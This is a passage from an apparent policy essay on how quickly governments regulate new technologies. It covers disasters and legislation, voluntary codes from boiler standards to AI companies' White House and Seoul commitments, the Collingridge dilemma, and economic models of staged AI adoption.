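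After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, for example, the share of Americans who wanted more nuclear plants fell from 57 to 46 per cent in two months in one poll. But the House rejected proposals to refuse licences to new plants in states without an approved evacuation plan, by 235 to 147, and to pause construction permits for six months, by 254 to 135. It did vote, by 217 to 161, to make the regulator report which reactors met its safety rules.

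Disasters may still help regulation pass, despite Kahn's result. Reformers may save their boldest proposals for the weeks after a disaster, and bold proposals get fewer votes. Many of these measures might never have reached a vote without the disaster. The study also counts only key votes chosen by an environmental group, so it leaves out uncontroversial responses, such as extra money for training nuclear inspectors, which the House approved by 350 to 10. But the study does undermine the idea that a shocked legislature will pass whatever reformers propose.

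Disasters plausibly speed up regulation, but the size of the effect is unknown. Measuring it would require a list of every serious accident involving a technology, whether or not a law followed, to see how often laws followed and how soon. No such list exists for the technologies compared here.

### Has faster adoption shortened the lag?

New technologies now spread much faster than they used to, but the dates give little evidence that this shortens the lag before regulation. Harm reaches more people sooner, so officials should notice it sooner. However, companies also become rich and popular sooner, and millions of people may depend on a product by the time a problem is clear.

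| Technology | Years from first sale to mass use | Years from first sale to first maker rule |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | 4 | 21 |
| Internet | 9 | 9 |
| Steamboats | 23 | 31 |
| Cars | 24 | 70 |
| Electricity | 38 | 6 |
| Aircraft | over 41 | 17 |

Electricity and aircraft spread most slowly, and they are the only two of the six technologies whose makers came under safety rules before mass use. Social media spread fastest and had one of the longer lags before regulation. Six cases are too few to show that fast adoption delays regulation, but slow adoption did give governments more time to act before most people were exposed.

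Studies of American states measure how quickly a law spreads after one state adopts it. In 1969 the political scientist Jack Walker compared the spread of 88 state programmes and found that larger and richer states generally adopted them earlier. He expected laws to spread faster as communications improved. In 2009 Sean Nicholson-Crotty compared dozens of policies and found that laws on subjects the public cares about spread quickly if they are simple. Legislators copy them without waiting to see how they work elsewhere.

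Two technology laws are consistent with Walker's expectation. States took about fifty years to adopt driving licences, from 1903 to 1954, but only sixteen years to adopt laws requiring companies to tell people when their personal data has leaked, from California in 2002 to Alabama in 2018. This is only one comparison, and a notification law is easier to copy than a licensing system, which needs examiners. Even in the faster case, the first state law came 13 years after the public could first buy internet access.

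## Did early soft law help?

In all seven histories, some form of soft law existed before governments imposed safety rules on a technology's makers. Supporters of soft law expect it to protect people while legislators work out what to require. Critics suspect that companies use it to delay binding rules.

The answer depends on what "help" means, so it is worth asking three separate questions about each programme:

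- Did companies behave differently because of it?
- Did its text later become law?
- Did it postpone a law that people needed?

Whether early soft law changed behaviour is the hardest question to answer, because companies that join a voluntary programme may differ from those that don't, and a whole industry may be improving anyway. Truman credited his highway safety conferences with a fall in the death rate that had begun years earlier. The most useful studies compare companies that joined a programme with similar companies that stayed out, but few programmes have been studied this way.

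### The engineers' boiler code

Factory boilers kept exploding after the steamboat era. In March 1881, Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported that 170 American boilers had exploded the year before, killing 259 people. By the early 1900s, explosions and other serious accidents were killing 400 to 500 people a year, according to *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, a history by Cook, a California safety engineer. By then, though, the country also had many more boilers.

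Insurers acted before most governments did. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured. In 1888 it wrote construction standards, which the boiler makers' association adopted a year later, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. Boiler insurers spent about half their premium income on inspection, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (around 1916). In 1915, inspectors found 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 as dangerous.

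On 10 March 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. Another exploded in nearby Lynn the next year. Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1909 and Ohio followed in 1911, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The society issued a national code in 1914 and published it in 1915. Some binding law therefore came before the code, which is the best-known soft law on boilers.

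The state laws also gave boiler makers a reason to want the code, because each state was writing different rules and a company had to meet all of them to sell across the country. But ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* describes makers who opposed limits on pressure, railway managers who wanted different inspections, and a Philadelphia engineer who accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company.

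California adopted the code for new boilers from 1 January 1917, after committees of makers, users, insurers and trade unions had worked on the state's rules for two years. Western manufacturers worried that eastern companies would take over the market. Cook reports that California's leading manufacturer instead built more boilers in the next three years than in the previous ten, at 30 per cent lower cost, though wartime demand may have contributed. By 1921 at least seven states required new boilers to meet the code, and their chief inspectors had formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which one of its founders called the "enforcement body" of the code committee.

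ASME says 49 of the 50 states have now adopted at least parts of the code. Adoption has been less complete for pressure vessels, the tanks that hold gases or liquids under pressure. In 2009 the head of the US Chemical Safety Board was still urging more states to use the code for them (Snow 2009, *CSB chairman wants more states to adopt ASME pressure vessel code*).

No controlled study shows how many lives the code saved. The Hartford company's records, which Cook quotes, suggest that inspected boilers got safer. In 1920 its inspectors found about 54 defects per 100 internal inspections, about 6 of them dangerous, compared with averages of 143 and 16 since 1866. But makers had also replaced iron with steel over those years, and a half-century average doesn't show how much of the fall came after 1915.

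Railway locomotives are a rough comparison. Their boilers were mostly uninsured, and they exploded often enough to wreck trains and damage nearby buildings. The Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal agency, then took control of their design and inspection, and Fitch noticed fewer explosions within a year or two. Inspection seems to have worked whether an insurer or a government did it.

### The chemical industry's code

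In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts, according to Nash, who studied these codes. The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted such a code, Responsible Care, in 1989 and required every member to follow it.

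Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes", which a company could in principle satisfy by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress, and one board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a company for falling short.

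The best-known evaluation is King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the reports of toxic releases that companies had to file with the government. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size and type.

Members of Responsible Care were larger and better known than other companies, and dirtier for their line of business. They also improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme did no good than that it did harm. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the period, so that total alone could have made the programme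 look like a success.

A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found a worse result. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. The study covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and used statistical methods meant to correct for differences between companies that chose to join and those that did not.

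The same two economists found that Responsible Care reduced accidents. The main method in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) gives a fall of 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, or 69.3 per cent. A second method gives a fall of only 0.66, which would be about 15 per cent from the same starting point. Even the smaller fall implies savings of $180 million a year.

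The most likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys a company's own plant and may kill its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Companies therefore had their own reasons to use advice on preventing accidents.

Critics had said the program lacked outside certification, and the association made it compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* and found that the change had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing safety and pollution, and a company can have such a system without polluting less.

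Critics could also say that Responsible Care was meant to keep the government out. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) gives avoiding government intervention as one of the reasons for the programme. If so, it failed, since Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990 and federal rules on handling dangerous chemicals at work followed in 1992. An early draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) reports that laws covered 13 per cent of the programme's activities in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002.

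### Asking companies for information

Nanomaterials contain particles about a thousand times thinner than a human hair, or smaller, and a familiar chemical can behave differently at that size. In the 2000s, regulators did not know which nanomaterials companies were making or how toxic they were, so Britain and the United States asked companies for this information.

The British scheme ran from September 2006 to September 2008 and received 13 submissions, two from universities. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened its own programme in January 2008. By that December, 29 companies had reported on 123 materials, but only four had agreed to the more demanding option of developing new safety data. The EPA estimated that about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale had not been reported.

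Both schemes failed to collect the information requested because companies had little reason to take part. Participants had to do the paperwork and risked drawing attention to their products, while companies that ignored the request lost nothing. France made annual reporting compulsory from 2013. The EPA issued a compulsory one-time reporting rule in January 2017, eight years after its own report had shown that voluntary reporting would not supply the missing information. The voluntary programme can account for only a small part of that wait, because it ended in 2009.

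### Website privacy

The Clinton administration's 1997 policy left adults' online privacy to voluntary rules. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) checked the results by visiting more than 1,400 websites. Over 85 per cent collected personal information, but only 14 per cent told visitors anything about how they used it, and about 2 per cent had a comprehensive privacy policy. Congress passed its children's privacy law a few months later.

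The FTC gave the industry more time on adults' privacy. In July 1999, after an academic survey found privacy notices on about two-thirds of sites, it told Congress that a law was not yet needed. Its own survey in 2000 found some kind of privacy notice on 88 per cent of sites. Only 20 per cent even partly met all four of the FTC's standards, which were to tell people about data collection, give them a choice, let them see their data and keep it secure. Some of the increase in notices came from surveying busier sites in 2000. That does not explain the gap between 88 and 20 per cent, since both figures describe the same sites.

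In May 2000 the commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress for a law. A new chairman withdrew the request in October 2001 and promised more enforcement of existing law instead.

This is the clearest case of soft law postponing legislation, because the FTC gave the industry's progress as its reason for waiting, though Congress might have passed nothing anyway. The notices did have one legal effect, because the FTC could already punish companies for deceiving customers, and breaking a posted privacy policy counts as deception. It brought its first such case in 1998 against GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages.

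### Europe's codes for platforms

In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. Campaign groups tested the promise by reporting posts and recording what happened.

| Test | Reports reviewed within 24 hours | Reported posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| Early 2019 | 89% | 72% |
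| 2022 | 64% | 64% |

The companies clearly changed their behavior. But Germany was preparing its Network Enforcement Act during the early tests, so the threat of fines may have influenced them more than the code did. Performance also slipped later, when the tests had become routine. A higher removal rate is not always better, because some reported posts may have been legal.

The code on disinformation, which Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed in 2018, was much harder to assess because the companies reported on themselves and used different definitions. In 2020 the Commission concluded that it could not properly measure progress. A stricter version followed in 2022, and Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk, left it in May 2023.

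Both codes became part of the Digital Services Act's system in 2025. They remain voluntary, but outside auditors must now check whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they have signed. The prospect of closer checks made some companies more careful about what they promised. In January 2025, for example, Google told the Commission that it would not follow the disinformation code's proposal to add fact-checks to search results and YouTube videos.

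### What AI companies promised

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House. These included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, and reporting publicly on what models can do. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was about 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

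The scores are hard to interpret. Companies scored zero for precautions they kept secret, though secrecy is sensible for some security measures. The average score for labelling AI-made images and sound was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made neither passed automatically. Above all, the audit has no comparison group, so it can't show whether companies acted because of the commitments. Every company reported what its models could do, but they would surely have done that anyway to sell them. The seven companies that signed first scored 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the September group, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing practices already suited the commitments.

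The commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more specific. Companies promised to publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which risks from a model would be intolerable and what the company would do if a model reached that point. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in extreme cases. By November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

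The Seoul commitments probably changed some behaviour, because twelve companies eventually published frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the summit, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, describes those frameworks as the inspiration for the commitments. The summit therefore seems to have spread an existing practice to more companies.

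*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The criteria are demanding for a new industry, but a company that copied the best existing practice on each one would have scored 54 per cent. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development, and seven gave internal auditors no role.

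These scores rate companies' documents rather than their conduct. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for outside reviews because it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission such reviews.

Companies have also rewritten the frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions made commitments weaker or vaguer without a clear justification. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

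That argument has some merit, and it is also why Ford's competitors gave safety little priority in the 1950s. A promise that costs a company money is hard to keep if its rivals have not made it or can drop it.

Parts of the Seoul approach have since become law. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though what counts as a violation is unclear. The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet them. Companies that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Most of the leading American developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that did not sign must still obey the Act and show compliance in some other way.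 The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026, so it is too early to measure what the code has achieved.

It is harder to say whether the promises postponed American law. The companies that made commitments at the White House said they would keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI contained binding requirements, but it was rescinded in January 2025. The voluntary commitments outlasted the order, but there is no good evidence that they caused its repeal.

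### Why some programmes worked

Most of these programmes asked for reasonable things. They differed much more in who checked compliance and what happened to companies that ignored them.

| Programme | Who checked | What a company risked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler code | Insurers and state inspectors | Losing insurance, or breaking state law | Probably safer boilers |
| Responsible Care, before 2005 | The companies | Almost nothing | Fewer accidents, no less pollution |
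| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Outside auditors of management systems | Loss of membership | No measurable further change |
| Nanomaterial reporting | Nobody | Nothing | Very few reports |
| Website privacy | FTC surveys | A new law | Many more notices, few full protections |
| EU hate speech code | Campaign groups | A new law | Faster removal, which later slipped |
| White House AI commitments | Independent researchers | Bad publicity | Uneven, with no comparison group |
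| Seoul AI commitments | Independent researchers | Bad publicity | Twelve of twenty published frameworks |

Outside checking helps only if the inspector looks at what matters. A boiler inspector checked the boiler itself for cracks, while Responsible Care's auditors checked management systems. Audits of management systems do sometimes work, though. According to the draft by Vidovic and colleagues, two of the more careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, found that certified plants cut pollution more than others.

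Insurers make good inspectors because they pay for the damage when they miss a hazard. They funded Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark American retailers and wholesale buyers came to expect on electrical goods. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that no law directly required companies to follow the laboratory's standards, though binding codes and court decisions later relied on them. Buyers and insurers could enforce the standards by refusing to deal with companies that didn't follow them. This works less well when the victims are outside the transaction, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant.

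The threat of law seems to matter even when a programme has its own inspectors. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite researchers who consider it highly successful. The institute dealt with few companies and was backed by a government regulator. It twice gave its findings to the regulator, which in one case shut a plant down. Nuclear insurers also send specialist engineers to inspect plants, according to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024).

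But the threat of regulation can lose its effect. Websites posted notices while Congress was considering a privacy law, and they had less reason to go further after 2001. Platforms reviewed hate speech reports more slowly in 2022 than in 2019.

These conclusions rest on a handful of programmes, and the conditions tend to occur together. Governments threaten laws mostly when the public is angry, and that anger may change companies' behaviour by itself. King gives a similar list of what effective programmes share in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*: first pressure from governments or campaign groups, then impartial evaluation and a forum for changing the rules.

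### The case for soft law

Soft law can be fast. The first White House commitments came eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, while the EU's AI Act took almost three years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to approval in March 2024. Halfway through, legislators had to add rules for foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots, because the original draft did not fit them. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) argue that the Act might have been largely useless for such models if they had become widely used after it passed. They see soft law as a way to test rules before making them binding, but not as a substitute for them.

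Speed is not guaranteed, though. Massachusetts had a boiler law five years before the engineers finished their code.

The need for expertise is a stronger argument. Few legislators could have specified how thick a boiler plate should be, and fewer could design a test for a dangerous AI model. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, write that almost all government efforts to regulate AI have turned to outside standards bodies for this reason. But private experts then decide questions that voters should, such as how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark propose that governments set the goals and license private regulators, which companies would have to hire. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies such a system would cover, but the idea has a precedent. From 1917, California examined and certified insurance companies' boiler inspectors and accepted their inspections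 in place of its own.

Soft law is also easier to revise, which matters for a technology that changes every few months. Who can revise it matters just as much. ASME published new editions of the boiler code as engineering improved, and in 1916 it formed a committee of officials from the states and cities that were adopting the code, according to ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology*. California printed the 1914 edition in its regulations and replaced it with the 1924 edition in 1925, so ASME's engineers could propose a weaker rule but could not impose it on the state.

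An AI company can change its own framework whenever it likes. SB 53 requires it to publish and explain any significant change within 30 days. But the fines are for breaking the framework the company wrote, so a company can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less.

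## Would earlier regulation have been better?

Earlier rules would probably have saved lives where people already knew the danger and a test or fix was cheap, as with poisonous solvents in medicines and weak door latches in cars. Where nobody knew what would go wrong, an early rule could easily have guarded against the wrong danger, as the red flag law did. Whether to act early or wait therefore depends on how people learn about a technology's harms and whether they can undo a mistake.

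### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British researcher, gave the best-known account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

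His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how companies designed cars and how people used them, but it could not have foreseen air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Decades later these effects were obvious, but other technologies had developed around the car, so changing it meant changing them too.

The dilemma fits air pollution much better than it fits crashes. Engineers knew how to make crashes less deadly well before Congress acted, and the solvent in Elixir Sulfanilamide was a known poison, so ignorance was not the obstacle in either case. Legislators could have required companies to test their products without having to predict the dangers themselves.

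Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless, so he advised people to choose technologies and policies that are easy to correct. Mistakes should be quick and cheap to discover, and people should be able to fix them before they do much damage. In practice, according to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, this means many small units instead of a few large ones, low fixed costs, short building times, and several competing designs. Collingridge admitted that this flexibility costs money, since large units are often cheaper to run.

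Croy objects that nobody can work out how much to spend on flexibility. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Some goals, such as finding a cure for AIDS, are also urgent enough to justify a less flexible approach. Croy's more modest advice is to ensure that at least some of the options under development are easy to correct.

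The objection holds when flexibility is expensive, but some precautions are cheap and useful whatever the harm turns out to be. Inspectors used ordinary order slips to trace the elixir, and a duty to notify buyers of defects works for both brakes and fuel tanks.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much the ability to withdraw a technology matters. Suppose a technology has a 0.8 probability of yielding a benefit of 1 a year for ten years, and a 0.2 probability of causing a loss of 8 a year instead. For simplicity, later years count as much as earlier ones.

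The expected result of each year of full use is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 8 = −0.8. If people learn after one year whether the technology is safe, and then use it only if it is, the expected result for the other nine years is 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. The choices compare as follows.

| Choice | Year 1 | Years 2 to 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release, withdrawn after a year if harmful | −0.8 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Full release that nobody can withdraw | −0.8 | 9 × −0.8 = −7.2 | −8 |
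| Wait a year, which reveals the truth | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 10% trial, withdrawn after a year if harmful | −0.08 | 7.2 | 7.12 |
| 10% trial that nobody can withdraw | −0.08 | 7.2 − 1.44 = 5.76 | 5.68 |

The 1.44 in the last row is the expected loss from being unable to end a harmful trial for nine more years (0.2 × 0.8 × 9).

Waiting has the highest value, but only 0.8 more than a full release that people can withdraw. Being able to withdraw raises the value of a full release by 14.4, from −8 to 6.4. Waiting wins only because the truth comes out during the year without anyone having to do anything to learn it. If nobody learns anything during the year, the same choice returns with nine years left, and a full release that people can withdraw is worth 5.6 instead of 6.4. If they cannot withdraw it, the best choice is never to release the technology, which is worth 0.

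### Harms that a trial misses

The trial does well in the table because it always reveals the truth there, but a real trial may be too small to catch a rare harm. If a product injures one user in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one injury, and somebody still has to recognise the cause.

If a trial detects a harmful technology with probability *p*, and a clean result leads to a full release that nobody can withdraw, the total value is 12.96*p* − 7.28. This is 5.68 when the trial always detects the harm, as in the table, but about −3.9 when *p* is 0.26. The trial has to detect the harm at least 56 per cent of the time to be better than never releasing the technology. A weak trial can therefore do damage by making people confident enough to release a harmful technology.

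Adding more people to a trial does not help with slow harms. If the harm takes five years to appear, the trial must last five years too. Its value then falls to 3.6 if people can withdraw the technology and 2.8 if they cannot. A full release is worth even less. Each year that a harmful technology stays in full use lowers the expected value by 1.6, so a release that people withdraw after five years is worth 8 − 5 × 1.6 = 0.

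The result is the same if the harm is obvious after one year and the government takes four more to act. Withdrawing a technology may be technically simple but politically slow. Anyone who defends early release by saying that governments can correct mistakes later has to show that governments will do so promptly.

Other harms appear only when nearly everyone uses a technology. A trial that gave one pupil in ten a social media account could not show what happens to a school when all the pupils have one. Staged release can help reveal such harms if whole communities get the technology at different times, as colleges did with Facebook, though nobody planned that launch as a test.

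### Three economic models

Three recent economic models of the same choice for AI reach different conclusions, mainly because they make different assumptions about where knowledge of the harm comes from.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2023, published in a journal in 2024) presents a model in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, but nobody knows in advance whether it will. If it does, the industries using it suffer damage, and some of them cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, at the same rate no matter how many industries have switched.

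Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, beginning with the industries where it could do the least damage. In one numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology can cause a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance falls to about 8 per cent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8 per cent.

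Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's power, so faster improvement increases the potential harm. Faster improvement also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison.

The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrative. The 20 per cent chance is double the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, and Acemoglu and Lensman say that all such values are hugely uncertain. They also acknowledge that early use may help people learn, which would weaken the case for waiting.

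Their argument about companies depends less on the numbers. A company that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too soon. A tax set separately for each industry would correct this, but the government would need to know in detail how much damage the technology does in each one. A simpler policy is to ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until a set date and allow it in the others.

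*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people learn about harms from using the technology. Its model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. When society can reverse the decision, releasing the technology everywhere at once can be best, even if people expect it to do more harm than good in the first period. In the worked example, a full release loses 0.8 in its first year but is worth 6.4 overall.

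Gans compares this with learning in a laboratory, which does not require anyone to adopt the technology. The table shows how being able to learn changes how fast society should adopt the technology in period one. An optimist here is someone who, before learning anything, expects the benefits to outweigh the harms.

| | If society can reverse adoption | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
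| Learning in a laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Surprisingly, a pessimist who would otherwise reject an irreversible technology may accept a little of it to learn more about it, provided the odds are not too bad.

Gans argues that laboratory testing suits medicines and building materials but is less reliable when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. For example, generative AI may make it harder to assess students and so discourage them from studying, but over a longer period it may also give them a personal tutor. A short test could detect the drop in studying and miss the benefits of tutoring.

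Gans's case for speed depends on the government stopping the technology as soon as it sees the harm. That is roughly true of drugs when an agency is ready to seize them, but it is a poor description of what happened with cars or social media.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale back. People learn both as the technology grows and as time passes, and some side effects become visible only after enough time at a large enough scale. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is more willing to take risks because it suffers less of the harm or keeps more of the gains than society does. The regulator knows neither what the company has learned nor how much risk it is willing to take.

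Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can get the best guaranteed result by capping how far the technology may have grown by each date, and raising or holding the cap as new information arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose, given what it knows, if it controlled the technology itself. The company may go slower, which can only help society, because a company that likes risk and still holds back probably has a good reason.

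Among the policies with the best guarantee, the adjustable cap is also the only one that the regulator would never have reason to abandon. This matters because a regulator may announce a strict policy and later prefer to drop it, and companies will anticipate this.

The proof assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and fully enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be, who should set it and how anyone would monitor it. These questions took the longest to settle for cars and medicines, so the model is more useful as a guide to the form of a rule than as evidence that governments could apply one.

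### Recombinant DNA

American biologists came close to adopting such a policy in the 1970s. Recombinant DNA research moves genes from one species into the cells of another, usually bacteria. Scientists first reported the technique in 1972, and within a year some worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. Microbes that escape a lab multiply, and nobody can recall them. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments.

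In February 1975, 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. They agreed that most of the work should resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended that protection be strictest at the beginning and change as people learned more. The participants also agreed to put off a few kinds of experiment, including work with the genes for toxins.

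The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of America's medical research, issued guidelines on 23 June 1976 that took effect that day for its own laboratories and the researchers it funded (NIH, 1976). They set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary hospital laboratory to sealed cabinets that scientists reached into through gloves. Many experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines banned deliberate release into the environment and required special permission to grow more than 10 litres of certain cultures.

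The rules did not bind private companies. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, but Congress passed none of them (Talbot, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*). Most companies still followed the guidelines as soft law, and by 1983, 51 had registered their safety committees with NIH. Some asked to exceed the 10-litre limit so that they could produce insulin and growth hormone, and NIH approved these requests after review. The limit was therefore a cap on scale that officials raised as evidence came in, much like the one Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend.

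Officials soon loosened the other rules too. Experts at a workshop in June 1977 agreed that the main laboratory strain of bacteria was harmless and that inserting foreign genes could not make it cause disease. In December 1978 NIH lowered the containment levels and began letting anyone propose further changes to the guidelines, which it would publish for comment at least 30 days before an open meeting. After that the guidelines changed about every three months. In July 1981 NIH exempted work with the main strain, which accounted for about 80 per cent of all studies, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson 1982). But in 1982 its advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the remaining rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

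The precautions required money and time. Time's *Doomsday* reported that universities built special laboratories and NIH converted part of an old germ-warfare centre. Walter Gilbert of Harvard took a team to a British germ-warfare establishment to use a laboratory with the highest level of containment. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA*, Gilbert recalled that they spent a month trying to make human insulin in bacteria and failed. But the rules did not hold the field back for long. A rival team made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and the FDA approved it as a medicine in 1982, ten years after the first recombinant DNA experiments.

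The benefits of the rules are less clear. After ten years and millions of altered bacterial cultures, nobody had demonstrated any hazard, and Talbot concluded that scientists had overestimated the risks at first. So there is no evidence that the strict rules prevented an accident. They were a precaution against a risk that turned out to be small, and they let the work continue while scientists measured the danger.

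The guidelines worked partly because the conditions were unusually good. Scientists themselves had asked for restrictions, one agency funded enough of the research for its rules to matter, and much of the risk could be studied in a laboratory. The rules were also easy to change. If Congress had written the 1976 containment levels into a statute, loosening them every few months would have been impractical.

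### Nuclear power

Civilian nuclear power was also regulated before it was in commercial use, but it turned out much less flexible. Under a 1946 Act, the US government owned the country's reactors and their fuel. A 1954 Act let private companies build and run reactors, with separate licences from the Atomic Energy Commission for construction and operation. America's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station began generating electricity at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in December 1957, so the regulatory lag from first commercial use was negative.

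American nuclear power has a strong safety record. Its worst power station accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, released little radiation, and official studies found no detectable effect on health. Licensing helped, though companies also had good reason to protect such expensive reactors.

After inflation, reactors completed in the late 1980s cost several times as much to build as those completed in the early 1970s, but it is difficult to say how much of the increase was due to regulation. Regulators had demanded more safety equipment, sometimes halfway through construction, but high interest rates and slow growth in demand for electricity also hurt the industry. Regulators authorised no new power reactor between 1979 and 2011. Where companies burned coal instead, the caution probably led to more deaths, because air pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than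 nuclear power does.

Early rules did not guarantee an independent regulator either. The Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and critics doubted that it could do both. Congress split the two jobs in 1974, seventeen years after the Shippingport plant opened.

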